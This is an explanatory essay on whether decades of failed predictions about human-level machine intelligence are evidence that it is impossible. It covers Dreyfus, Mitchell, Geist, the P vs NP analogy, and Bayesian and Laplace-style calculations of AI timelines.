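These problems might have been limited to the programs of 1965, so Dreyfus needed a further argument to show that they were permanent. He asked how a computer would bet on a horse race. It could consider each horse's age, jockey and past results, and might do quite well. But sometimes the result depends on other facts, such as whether the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner or the horse is allergic to goldenrod. A program that checked everything that could matter would never finish, while one limited to a fixed list would sometimes miss what an intelligent person would notice. A second program could choose the relevant facts for the first, but it would need its own way to decide what is relevant, and so on without end.

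Dreyfus therefore predicted that programs would continue to improve at tasks with explicit rules and few enough possibilities to calculate, but would make little progress in chess and none in everyday activities such as conversation. He thought researchers should work on partnerships between people and computers and, in the long run, on "non-digital automata".

### What did he mean by a digital computer?

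The horse-race argument assumes that somebody has to state the facts and the test of relevance explicitly for the computer. A program that learns what to pay attention to from thousands of examples is different, because nobody has written down the test it applies. So the argument is much stronger against the methods of the time than against digital computers in general.

Dreyfus granted that the brain presumably obeys physics and that a digital computer with enough time and memory could in principle simulate it. He dismissed the idea as impractical because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. If a digital computer could simulate a brain even in principle, then being digital cannot by itself stop a machine from coping with ambiguity. Yet later in the same paper he wrote that a digital computer cannot cope with ambiguity "by its very nature as a discrete machine".

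The two passages are consistent if the second is about computers that follow explicit rules for handling explicit facts. This charitable reading fits most of Dreyfus's examples, but he did not plainly say it, and Armstrong and colleagues do not credit him with it. Dreyfus later said that he had never claimed AI was impossible, and they answer that a forecaster should be judged by what he wrote at the time.

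Dreyfus had no background in computing, but he correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade and that good chess programs were a long way off. He also gave the right reasons, including the difficulty of ambiguity and the importance of unconscious processing. His main error was to take his conclusion too far. By 2014 digital computers could beat anyone at chess, produce understandable translations and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which relies on wordplay.

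Armstrong and colleagues conclude that it is very hard to tell in advance which outsiders to believe, since a reasonable person in 1965 would have trusted the experts. They don't infer from Dreyfus's success that outsiders are generally better judges, and doing so would be a mistake. His paper is famous partly because so much of it came true, and we hear less about critics who were wrong.

### How the field answered

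Newell, Simon and others criticised the paper vigorously. Papert (1968), an MIT researcher, wrote a long rebuttal called *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He complained that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine how an algorithm would do something as a reason to believe that no algorithm could. He also mocked Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong.

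Papert's complaint is a good one and also applies to Bar-Hillel's box-in-the-pen example. What a researcher could imagine in 1960 is a poor guide to what programs can ever do. But some of the optimists reasoned just as badly. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an early collection of AI papers, wrote that nobody had produced evidence of an insurmountable hurdle on the way to human intelligence. That is a fair reply to the claim that the goal is impossible, but no reason to expect success soon.

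### Method, schedule and goal

A typical prediction of the period made three claims: that machines could do a certain task, that a certain approach would get them to do it, and that this would happen by a certain date. If the date passes and no machine can do the task, we know only that the third claim was wrong.

We can count the failure against a method only if we have a reason to think that more time would not have helped. The combinatorial explosion is such a reason for exhaustive search. The failure counts against the goal of machine intelligence only if the reason covers every possible method. Dreyfus tried to give a reason that broad, but his argument covers only methods that rely on explicit facts and rules.

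Computers eventually achieved what Simon predicted in chess, but later than he expected. The expert systems of the 1980s are a better example of a failed method. Their rules came from interviews with specialists, and Mitchell points out that the specialists also relied on common sense they never thought to mention. The programs therefore broke down in unfamiliar situations, and the large ones were expensive to keep up to date. Another ten years of writing rules would probably not have fixed these problems.

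Researchers can give up on a method too early, though. The philosopher Dreyfus and his brother describe two rival schools of early AI, one that used logic to solve problems and one that used statistics to imitate how neurons learn. In 1969 Minsky and Papert showed that the second school's simple neural networks could solve only very limited kinds of problems. Networks with more layers could do more, but in the 1980s and 1990s they still worked only on fairly simple examples. These failures were partly due to inadequate equipment. After about 2010 the same general approach began to succeed on a large scale, because researchers now had huge collections of data from the web, fast parallel chips and better ways to train the networks.

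### Which obstacles gave way?

Learning from data removed the need to write down what people know without noticing it. The clearest case is translation, where early systems used grammars that linguists wrote by hand and later ones estimated patterns from large collections of translated text. Bostrom notes that the programmers of the later systems did not need to speak the languages. A program trained on enough text can learn that boxes can be found in playpens without anyone listing the sizes of boxes and pens. Speech and image recognition improved in much the same way.

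The combinatorial explosion remains, but researchers have found ways around it. In chess, they used a special-purpose algorithm and fast processors. Go has far more possible moves, and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at their recent rate. AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players in 2016. It used neural networks to pick promising moves, so it had to search only a small fraction of the possibilities. This is at least a rough substitute for the ability to zero in on part of the board, which Dreyfus thought programs lacked.

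Researchers made progress on the stalled tasks once the suspected obstacles were gone, which supports Bostrom's explanation. This doesn't show how much each obstacle mattered, because data, computing power and training methods all improved during the same years, and most of the successes used all three.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

Researchers still disagree about whether the common-sense problem has been solved. Mitchell argued in 2021 that it had not, and that people were again underestimating it. She blames this on four fallacies, including the first-step fallacy and the belief that what is easy for people is easy for machines.

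A third is what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called wishful mnemonics. A programmer who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands. McDermott advised calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. Mitchell finds the same problem in the names of tests. A program that outscores people on a "reading comprehension" test may have learned statistical shortcuts that work only on that test.

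The last is the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell cites research suggesting that human thought depends on the body and on emotion, and she doubts that anyone can separate out a purely rational intelligence.

Some of her examples soon became outdated. She opened with self-driving cars, which several companies had promised for 2020. They missed that date, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so the companies were wrong about the timing. She also listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved harder than expected, but chatbots came into wide use less than two years later. These chatbots used transformers, a type of neural network she had mentioned as a promising new approach.

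This is a problem for her use of the first-step fallacy. One of her examples was a description of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a step towards general intelligence. Larger models of the same kind later handled a much wider range of tasks, so GPT-3 was a step towards something more general, whether or not the same approach eventually produces HLMI.

Mitchell's point about easy and hard tasks has held up better, but it is difficult to use for forecasting. In 1965, translation was Dreyfus's plainest example of failure. By 2021, Mitchell counted it among the tasks that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines, but she still considered conversation hard. Both tasks became much easier once programs could learn from enormous amounts of text. There is no comparable record of housework to learn from, and household robots have progressed much more slowly than chatbots.

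Chatbots also count against the strongest version of the claim about bodies, since they do a good deal of intellectual work without one. A defender could answer that chatbots learned from the writing of people who have bodies. Mitchell's worry about shortcuts is harder to settle, because a high score on another test does not show how a program will behave in situations unlike its training. HLMI depends on whether the program still does the work in those situations, and people can disagree about whether to call this understanding.

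### Geist's reply to Bostrom

Unlike Mitchell, who thinks the obstacles lie between us and human-level AI, Edward Geist thinks the important ones lie beyond it. In *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?* (2015), a scathing review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Geist agrees with Bostrom that the technical hurdles "pose no barrier to the creation of human-level AI". But he argues that they probably prevent a machine from rapidly improving itself until nobody can stop it.

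Geist's main evidence is the General Problem Solver, which Newell and Simon began in the 1950s. In principle, it could solve any problem fully specified in symbols, and they even tried to get it to improve itself. It was bad at practical problems, most of which are problems precisely because nobody has fully specified them. In the 1970s Feigenbaum concluded that a program's power comes from its knowledge and that almost any method of inference will do. Geist argues that, if so, a machine cannot become superintelligent just by refining how it reasons. He adds that researchers had learned by the 1980s that more processing power and more data would always bring diminishing returns.

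Feigenbaum's conclusion has held up better than the expert systems based on it. Today's programs also depend heavily on knowledge, but they get most of it from data, so the slow work of writing rules by hand no longer limits them. Diminishing returns are a weaker argument for Geist's view. They slow progress only if the supply of computing power and data grows too slowly to offset them, and they are no reason to expect the slowdown to begin just above the human level.

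Chess and Go programs surpassed the best human players without stalling at their level. But the rules of both games are fully specified, so a program can play millions of games against itself and determine with certainty who won each one. A machine learning about medicine or politics would often have to wait for real-world results to test its conclusions, and Geist's argument is most plausible in fields like these.

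## When is repeated failure evidence that a goal is impossible?

Technical obstacles explain why the dates the pioneers predicted passed without HLMI. But those dates would also have passed if HLMI were impossible, so the failed predictions fit both explanations. They favour one explanation over the other only to the extent that they would be more likely if that explanation were true.

Bayes' theorem turns this idea into a calculation. A forecaster gives each hypothesis a prior, its probability before she considers the evidence. She multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The rescaled numbers are the posteriors, her probabilities after considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another, determines how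 much the evidence changes the odds between them. If the ratio is two, the odds in favor of the first hypothesis double.

### Seventy years without success

Suppose a forecaster in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, considered three hypotheses about HLMI. She gave a 60% probability to it being easy, so that people would probably build it within twenty years. She gave 30% to it being hard, so that they would probably need more than a century, and 10% to it being impossible for any computer.

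Seventy years later, nobody has built it. Suppose the chance of this was only 1% if HLMI is easy and 70% if it is hard. It was 100% if HLMI is impossible. (Apart from the 100%, these numbers are only an illustration.)

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of no success in 70 years | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 1% | 0.006 | 2% |
| Hard | 30% | 70% | 0.210 | 66% |
| Impossible | 10% | 100% | 0.100 | 32% |

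The three products sum to 0.316, and dividing each by this total gives the posterior probabilities. The failure almost rules out "easy" and raises the probabilities of the other two hypotheses.

The forecaster's probability for "impossible" has risen from 10% to 32%, mostly because the failures count against "easy". If she had only ruled out "easy" and divided its 60% between the other two in proportion to their original probabilities, "impossible" would have risen to 25%. The last seven points come from failure being somewhat more likely if the goal is impossible than if it is hard. She still thinks "hard" is 2.1 times as likely as "impossible", down from three times at the start.

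The result is very different if she never thought of "hard". With only the other two hypotheses, in the same proportion as before, she would start with 86% for "easy" and 14% for "impossible". After seventy years without success, she would give "impossible" 94%. Her arithmetic would be correct, but she would have left out the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. Anyone who assumes that HLMI must be either about as easy as Simon thought or impossible will make the same mistake by leaving out Bostrom's explanation, that the problem was harder than its pioneers foresaw.

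Further failure would still be evidence of impossibility. If a hard problem had the same 30% chance of being solved in every seventy-year period, "hard" and "impossible" would become equally likely after about 215 years. But this result depends on how hard the problem would be if it were possible. A problem that will probably take ten thousand years is almost as likely as an impossible one to remain unsolved after seventy, so seventy years of failure barely helps distinguish them. And if HLMI is possible but people will never find out how to build it, failure is just as certain as if it were impossible, so no amount of waiting can distinguish these two cases.

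### Absence of evidence

Failure can be evidence that HLMI is impossible. Some people would object that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but as a general rule this is wrong. Before a forecaster sees the outcome, her probability that HLMI is possible is an average of what it would be after a success and after a failure, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If a success would raise that probability, a failure must lower it for the average to come out right.

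A success can change the odds of a hypothesis much more than a failure does, though. Suppose biologists look for a fossil intermediate between two living species. They have a 5% chance of finding one if the species share an ancestor and a 0.1% chance of finding something that looks like one if they don't. Finding one would multiply the odds of a common ancestor by fifty. Finding nothing would multiply them by about 0.95, because most animals never become fossils and biologists would probably have found nothing either way. Similarly, a working HLMI would prove that HLMI is possible, while one more year without it should barely change the odds.

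Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, criticizes this account, which he calls the Probabilistic View. It holds that absence of evidence counts as evidence of absence when we would strongly expect to find evidence. He objects that scientists who study the distant past regularly argue from missing evidence even though they had little chance of finding any. On his own Pragmatic View, such an argument is warranted because it gives researchers a framework for investigating related hypotheses, such as why the evidence is missing.

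Brewer's view describes well how the missed dates have been most useful. They led people to ask what had stopped the early programs, and the answers, such as the combinatorial explosion, were more informative than the dates. But a failure that was likely anyway can be very weak evidence that the goal is impossible, even when it is a good reason to look for the cause.

### Why every due prediction has failed

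The calculation above used only the fact that seventy years have passed without HLMI. Adding the number of failed predictions would mostly count the same evidence twice.

Until somebody builds HLMI, every prediction that it would exist by a date now past is false, whether HLMI is impossible, a thousand years away or going to arrive next week. Once we know that HLMI does not exist yet, we therefore already know that all these predictions failed. If people had published ten times as many, ten times as many would have failed, and HLMI would be no less possible.

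Suppose ten people at a bus stop each guess that the bus will come within five minutes. After ten minutes all ten are wrong, but they have made only one observation, that no bus has come. That is some reason to suspect that the bus isn't running, and it would be just as strong a reason if one person had guessed, or a hundred.

Chess shows that a goal can be achievable even when every prediction that has come due has failed. In 1996, every prediction that a computer would beat the world chess champion in a match by then had been wrong, but a computer beat Kasparov the next year.

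This selection effect also distorts comparisons between optimists and sceptics. As long as there is no HLMI, the only predictions that can be right among those whose dates have passed are the ones that said "not yet", like the longest answers in the 1972 poll. Someone who said "never" can't be proven wrong until HLMI arrives. If it arrives next year, that person will have been wrong all along, despite having looked like one of the best forecasters until then.

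The number of failed predictions has a little value as evidence. If many people with different information had all expected success by 1980, their shared error would show that the problem looked much easier than it was. But most of the published forecasts came from a few groups whose members read one another's work, so their errors were not independent. A large number of predictions may also be a sign that many people were working on the problem, in which case it is better to measure the work directly.

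The amount of work matters because a year without a serious attempt is not really a trial. Bostrom argued in 1998 that all the early attempts had run on computers far too slow to succeed. Suppose a forecaster agrees and counts only fifteen of the seventy years as a fair test. If the chance of success in a fair year stays the same as in the earlier example, an easy problem now has a 37% chance of remaining unsolved and a hard one has a 93% chance. Her posteriors become 37% for "easy", 46% for "hard" and 17% for "impossible". The failed predictions change her beliefs much less than they did when all seventy years counted.

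### When a forecaster loses credibility

Missed dates are also evidence about how reliable the forecasters are. Someone who was confidently wrong about 1970 and 1985 deserves less trust about 2040, but that poor record doesn't show that what they predicted will not happen.

To see why this goes too far, suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that HLMI is possible. A famous researcher assures her that it is. She believes he is four times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false, so her probability rises to 80%. Later she learns that he would have said it either way, because his grants depended on it. His assurance is therefore not evidence that HLMI is possible, and she should go back to 50%.

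She should not lower her probability that HLMI is possible below 50%. Doing so would make sense only if the optimist were more likely to say that HLMI is possible when it is not, in which case she could learn from him by believing the opposite. But he always says that it is possible, whether or not it is.

How much a person should change her mind after the failed predictions depends on how much she relied on the optimists who made them. If she expected HLMI by 2000 only because Simon, Minsky and Good expected it soon, she has lost her only reason. But the failures don't weaken the argument that HLMI is possible because human brains are made of ordinary matter. That argument may still be bad, but she can check it without trusting anybody.

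The pioneers' missed dates are strong evidence that they misjudged how hard machine intelligence would be to achieve, but weaker evidence that they were wrong to think it possible. A person can easily be right that a problem has a solution and wrong about how difficult it is, as Simon was about chess.

The same holds for sceptics. Taube was wrong to say that computers could not translate. His error removes any support his opinion gave to the view that computers cannot think, but it is not evidence that they can.

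A forecaster who stops trusting the optimists should return to the prior she would have had without their predictions. Seventy years without machine intelligence is separate evidence. How far it should move her from that prior depends on how likely such a long wait would be if machine intelligence were impossible, compared with how likely it would be if machine intelligence were only harder than expected.

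### Flight and nuclear energy

Experts have also doubted things that were about to happen. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes several well-known cases. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1933, when physicists still had to split atoms laboriously by firing other particles at them, Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he oversaw the first one three years later.

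These people knew as much about their subjects as anyone alive. Yudkowsky argues that not knowing how to do something feels much the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two, so the feeling is poor evidence about timing. He does not claim that a prediction of "fifty years" means success is near, and notes that people also said flight was decades away when it really was.

His cases show that a leading expert's doubts don't prove that a goal is impossible. They can't show how often such doubts are mistaken, because he chose only cases in which the expert was wrong. Many more experts doubted perpetual motion machines, and all of them were right.

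Either side of a debate can easily find a historical example to support it. Someone who wants to dismiss a warning about a new technology can cite past worries about coffee, while someone who takes the warning seriously can cite tobacco or lead in petrol. Everybody already knew that some warnings come true and others don't, so one more example should hardly change anyone's mind, especially if the speaker went looking for it.

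We can learn more from how people found out whether a goal was possible than from counting the goals that proved possible and those that proved impossible. Counting would help if one kind of case were clearly more common, but nobody has a complete list of past doubts and warnings from which to take a fair sample, and people who disagree about AI will also disagree about which cases are similar to it. The same problem arises when someone offers a single example as a reminder of the many similar cases that the listener already knows.

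### Fusion, perpetual motion and the circle

Fusion power is one of the closer comparisons with HLMI. People have expected fusion power stations since the 1950s and still do not have one. Yet hardly anyone concludes that fusion is impossible, because it powers the sun and releases energy in hydrogen bombs. It is still unclear whether engineers can build a station that produces electricity at a reasonable price. We can't infer this from the sun, because its gravity holds its fuel together and engineers cannot reproduce gravity that strong.

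The brain plays a similar role in the case for HLMI. It is evidence that physics allows intelligence, but it leaves open whether anyone can build an intelligent computer. In both cases, decades of delay are a reason to expect high costs and a long wait, but hardly a reason to doubt that the goal is physically possible.

Perpetual motion is impossible. Inventors spent centuries building wheels that were meant to turn forever, and every wheel stopped. But physicists reject new designs because of the law of conservation of energy, not because of those failures. A machine that did work forever without taking in energy would have to create it, which the law forbids. Physicists have tested that law in countless experiments that have nothing to do with such machines. The law also applies to designs that nobody has thought of yet, which a list of past failures can't rule out.

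A proof settled the problem of squaring the circle, which is to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. A circle of radius 1 has area π, so the square needs sides of length √π. These tools can only produce lengths that come from whole numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. Every such length is a solution of some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is not a solution of any such equation. This means √π is not one either, so the construction is impossible.

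Lindemann's proof shows only that the circle cannot be squared with a compass and straightedge. Archimedes had already shown how to square it using a spiral, which the rules do not allow. So even when a proof of impossibility is valid, the goal may be achievable by another method, and anyone who claims to have such a proof about machines has to say exactly which machines it covers.

Even before Lindemann proved that the circle cannot be squared, the failed attempts were a reason to ignore new ones. In 1775, more than a century before his proof, the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine proposals for squaring the circle or for perpetual motion. This decision was reasonable. After hundreds of bad submissions, a busy academician can assume that the next one is not worth her time, even if she is far from certain that no solution exists. A funding agency might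 reasonably have treated HLMI proposals the same way in 1975. But the Academy's decision did not show that the circle could not be squared, and mathematicians went on to look for a proof.

### What makes a search informative

A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of someone rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. At the start she expects to need twenty rolls, and after any number of failures she still expects to need twenty more. Just before she succeeds, her estimate is far too high, but she has made no mistake. A predicted date that keeps slipping can therefore reflect honest uncertainty rather than wishful thinking.

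The die in the example certainly has a 1 on it. Suppose instead that she thinks there is a 10% chance that the manufacturer left it off. After sixty rolls without a 1, she should raise that to about 71%. The sixty failures are strong evidence because she knows that a normal die would show at least one 1 in sixty rolls about 95% of the time. If she did not know how many sides the die had, or whether anyone had rolled it properly, the same failures would be much weaker evidence.

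Computer scientists have also carried out a long search that comes closer to the known die. They call an algorithm fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of problems that a fast algorithm can solve, and NP is the class of problems for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. One problem in NP is 3-SAT, where the task is to set n switches so that they meet every condition on a list, each concerning three of the switches. Checking a setting is quick, but there are 2^n settings to try.

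Nobody has proved whether P and NP are the same, and The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described the question as unsolved in late November. If they are the same, then a fast algorithm for 3-SAT exists. Many computer scientists regard the repeated failure to find one as evidence that it is impossible, and most of their colleagues agree with the conclusion.

William Gasarch has polled researchers three times on whether P equals NP, most recently in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (2019). The share who believed that P and NP differ was 61% in 2002, 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. In the last poll, it was 99% among people who had thought seriously about the problem. Lipton (2024), in *Guess Which Way?*, reads the three results as growing confidence, but much of the growth seems to come from a change in the poll's format. In 2002, 22% said they did not know,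 whereas in 2019 Gasarch asked for a yes or a no on an online form. Opinion hardly changed among those who chose a side, with 87%, 91% and 88% believing that P and NP differ.

### Why do computer scientists trust their failures?

In *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson bases part of his argument on how widely researchers have searched. They have shown that tens of thousands of problems, including airline scheduling, protein folding and winning at Super Mario Bros., are NP-complete, which means that a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. They have also found fast algorithms for tens of thousands of other problems. A fast way to convert even one problem in the first group into a problem in the second would prove that P equals NP, but nobody has found such a conversion in half a century.

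People in very different fields were all looking for a fast way to solve NP-complete problems, though they didn't know their goal was shared until they understood NP-completeness. An airline planner and a biologist would have had different ideas, training and reasons to want an answer, but a fast algorithm from either of them could have been used to solve the others' problems quickly too.

The failures to find fast algorithms for NP-hard problems also follow a pattern, which is further evidence that P and NP differ. In the set cover problem, the task is to pick as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain all of n items. A simple fast algorithm always finds an answer at most ln(n) times larger than the best one. Researchers later proved that if any fast algorithm could guarantee even slightly better than ln(n), P would equal NP. The best known algorithm therefore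 already reaches the limit that applies if P and NP differ. Aaronson gives more examples and compares this limit to an invisible electric fence. If P and NP are equal, it is a strange coincidence that unrelated pieces of work keep stopping exactly where a limit would be if they differed.

An obvious objection is that nobody has proved that P and NP differ, either. If failure to find a fast algorithm is evidence that they differ, failure to find a proof should be evidence that they are equal. Aaronson raised this objection in an earlier post, *Reasons to believe* (2006). He later answered that proving no fast algorithm exists is usually much harder than finding one, and that researchers understand quite well why their present methods of proof fall short. They would probably have failed to find a proof even if P and NP differ, so the missing proof is weaker evidence than the missing algorithm.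 One commenter quoted in *Scott and P versus NP* (2006) adds that people have looked for algorithms for much longer, and much harder, than they have looked for such proofs.

Mathematicians often reason this way about statements they can't yet prove. In a 2023 article, the mathematician Timothy Gowers discusses George Pólya's rules for changing one's confidence in a conjecture. These rules now look like a form of Bayesian reasoning.

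The number of failed attempts is useless as evidence on whether P equals NP, as it is for HLMI. By September 2016, a public list contained 116 claimed solutions. Computer scientist Ken Regan counted them for *Our Thoughts on P=NP* (2020) and found 62 claiming that P equals NP and 49 claiming that it does not. If each failed proof were evidence against its conclusion, the list would be evidence against both answers.

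When predicted dates pass without a solution, that is also no evidence about whether P equals NP. In Gasarch's first poll, 17 of 100 respondents expected a solution before 2020. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (Lipton, 2019) discusses a *New Scientist* article that gave a solution by 2024 a probability of about 50%. The problem remained unsolved after all these dates.

### Could the experts still be wrong?

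Lipton and Regan, replying to Aaronson in *Could We Have Felt Evidence For SDP ≠ P?* (2014), argue that the search was narrower than it looks. Most people wanted algorithms they could use, and one that takes n^20 steps is no more useful than trying every setting. With a hundred switches, n^20 is 10^40, while the number of settings, 2^n, is only about 10^30. An n^20 algorithm would still prove that P equals NP, but hardly anyone was looking for one.

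The physicist Aram Harrow accepts that the failed search for algorithms is the stronger evidence, but he sees a possible argument against it. Researchers in many fields kept returning to a few kinds of algorithm. This may be because only a few kinds exist, or because the researchers had all learned similar mathematics. If they had, thousands of apparently independent searches were really one search repeated many times.

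Lipton and Regan add a historical example from linear programming, a common method of planning. In the 1970s, many people tried to prove that certain problems related to it were NP-hard, or at least as hard as every problem in NP. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan published a fast algorithm for linear programming, and his idea extends to a much wider class of problems. Lipton and Regan wonder whether an argument like Aaronson's would have convinced people before 1979 that no fast algorithm existed for the wider class. They admit this is speculation, but it is a fair warning that a fast algorithm can look impossible until somebody finds one.

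A more serious test may have come in 2026. Aaronson had argued that the near misses suggest the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P≠NP and holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially. Roughly, each extra switch multiplies the work by at least some fixed factor. In October, OpenAI said that its models had disproved the hypothesis, as Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) reports, and independent researchers began to examine the claim. According to Twyman's newsletter post *Another AI Breakthrough*, which relies partly on a chatbot's summary, the reviewers include Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis in 1999.

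If the result holds up, 3-SAT is easier than most experts believed, and capable people searched widely for decades without discovering this. It would not follow that P equals NP, because an algorithm can beat exponential time without running in polynomial time. But Aaronson's coincidences would need another explanation. Twyman reports that Ryan Williams of MIT, who is organising the review, thinks his colleagues should now take P=NP more seriously.

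By contrast, NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes an Anthropic AI model's claimed proof of a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture is an algebraic relative of P≠NP, and most experts expected it to be true. A computer program has checked the proof, but according to Anthropic's documentation no human mathematician had done so. If the proof is right, mathematicians failed for 47 years to prove something true, which fits Aaronson's view that such proofs are very hard to find.

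If the claims in both of these cases hold up, the goals were hard rather than impossible, despite decades of failure. But the two cases are not a fair sample. A discovery can end a search at any moment, but a search for something that doesn't exist ends only if someone proves that it doesn't, and many such searches may still be going on.

### How good was the search for HLMI?

The failure to build HLMI is much weaker evidence of impossibility than the failure to find fast algorithms. People still argue about what would count as HLMI, while computer scientists know exactly what would count as a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. For much of the seventy years, AI was a small field that used a few methods and computers that may have been far too slow. AI also has no counterpart to the results on set cover, because nobody has proved that a machine slightly better than the present ones would have consequences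 that most experts find incredible.

Aaronson's case depends on the fact that no problem has ever moved from the hard group to the easy one. In AI, by contrast, machines now do several things critics once thought they couldn't, including chess, translation and ordinary conversation.

Far more people now work on AI, with far more computing power and data than the pioneers had. Another twenty years of failure would therefore be better evidence that HLMI is impossible, or at least extremely hard, than the twenty years after Dartmouth were.

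A sceptic can reply that the tasks machines can now do are all narrower than HLMI, and that machines still lack general intelligence. That may be true, but before a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, every success had also been at something easier. To show that general intelligence is different, the sceptic needs an argument about intelligence or computers, which the missed predictions don't provide.

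## How much longer should failure so far make us expect to wait?

Even if HLMI is possible, seventy years without it should make us expect a longer wait. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Open Philanthropy, March 2021), Tom Davidson tried to calculate how much longer.

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956. Every year she learns how much research people are doing on AI, how much computing power they use and whether they have built AGI, but nothing else about what their programs can do. He asks what probability she should give in 2021 to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. By AGI he means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. This is a stricter target than HLMI.

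### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen on each of the N days so far. After three days, 100% would be too confident. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day and that, before any observations, every chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of another sunrise is then (N+1)/(N+2), which is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

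For AGI, each year is a trial, and every trial so far has failed. After n failures, Laplace's rule gives the next year a 1/(n+2) chance of success. There were 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. The chance that all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. The rule gives AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

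Davidson rejects this answer because the same rule, applied in 1956 before any failures, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years. Even the organisers of the Dartmouth conference did not promise that. Because the rule starts out far too optimistic, its estimate is still too high after 64 failures.

The rule's answer also depends on how long she makes each trial. The chance of success in the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials, 91% with one-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. The results differ because the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, however short it is.

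### Davidson's formula

Davidson keeps the idea of repeated trials but lets the forecaster choose four things that she would otherwise take from Laplace:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success she gives to the first trial, before she has seen any failures. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes controls how fast failures lower that chance. Laplace's rule has one, the imaginary success she starts with. A higher number makes her slower to change her mind.
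- The start date is when she begins to count. Failures before then tell her very little about later chances.
- A trial can be a calendar year, or a fixed percentage increase in research or computing power.

If the first-trial probability is 1/X and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success in the next trial after n failures is 1/(X + n/v). With one virtual success, this is 1/(X + n), so a forecaster who starts at 1/300 will be at 1/364 after 64 failures.

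To find the chance that the first n trials all fail, we multiply their separate chances of failure:

(X−1)/X × X/(X+1) × … × (X+n−2)/(X+n−1) = (X−1)/(X−1+n)

For X = 300, the chance of no AGI in the first 64 years is 299/363, and the chance of none in the first 80 is 299/379. Dividing the second fraction by the first gives the chance of no AGI in the last sixteen years, given none in the first 64. That chance is 363/379, or about 96%, which leaves about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

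By the same formula, the chance of having had no success falls to one half when n = X−1, so a forecaster with X = 300 would have said in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of arriving within 299 years. After 64 years of failure, she would need another 363 years for an even chance. With one virtual success, each year of failure adds exactly one year to this median wait, whatever X is. Her predicted date therefore moves two years later each year, twice as fast as in the pattern that Bostrom describes.

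Sixty-four extra years change the forecast much less for someone who expected to wait three centuries for AGI than for someone who expected it in a year or two. If the forecaster with X = 300 had ignored all the failures, she would have given sixteen years of work a 5.1% chance of success instead of 4.2%, so her doubts come almost entirely from the 1/300 she started with. Davidson concludes that the failures alone can't justify a probability much below 5% for AGI by 2036. Within his model, someone that sceptical must have expected before research began that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

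He also warns against the popular shortcut of assuming that whatever has gone on for Y years will probably go on for about another Y. By that reasoning, a month-old building would probably stand for only about another month. The shortcut works only once something has lasted much longer than we first expected.

### How much should each failure count?

Suppose a forecaster starts by putting the chance of success in the next year at 1/100, then sees fifty years of failure. With one virtual success, her estimate for the following year falls to 1/150. With a tenth of a virtual success it falls to 1/600, and with ten, only to 1/105. Davidson finds 1/600 too low, because fifty failures are not very surprising if each year had a 1% chance of success. He finds the update with ten virtual successes too small, because even a hundred years of failure, which should surprise her somewhat, would only lower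 her estimate to 1/110.

Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report, connected this choice to the forecaster's reference classes, the sets of past cases she compares AGI with. AGI loosely resembles several kinds of project that differ greatly in difficulty, so failures should change her mind faster than if she knew of many projects that closely resembled AGI and were all about equally hard. In that case she could be confident about AGI's difficulty, and failures should hardly change her estimate. Davidson prefers to use between half a virtual success and one. At X = 300, using a half instead of one lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 3.6%.

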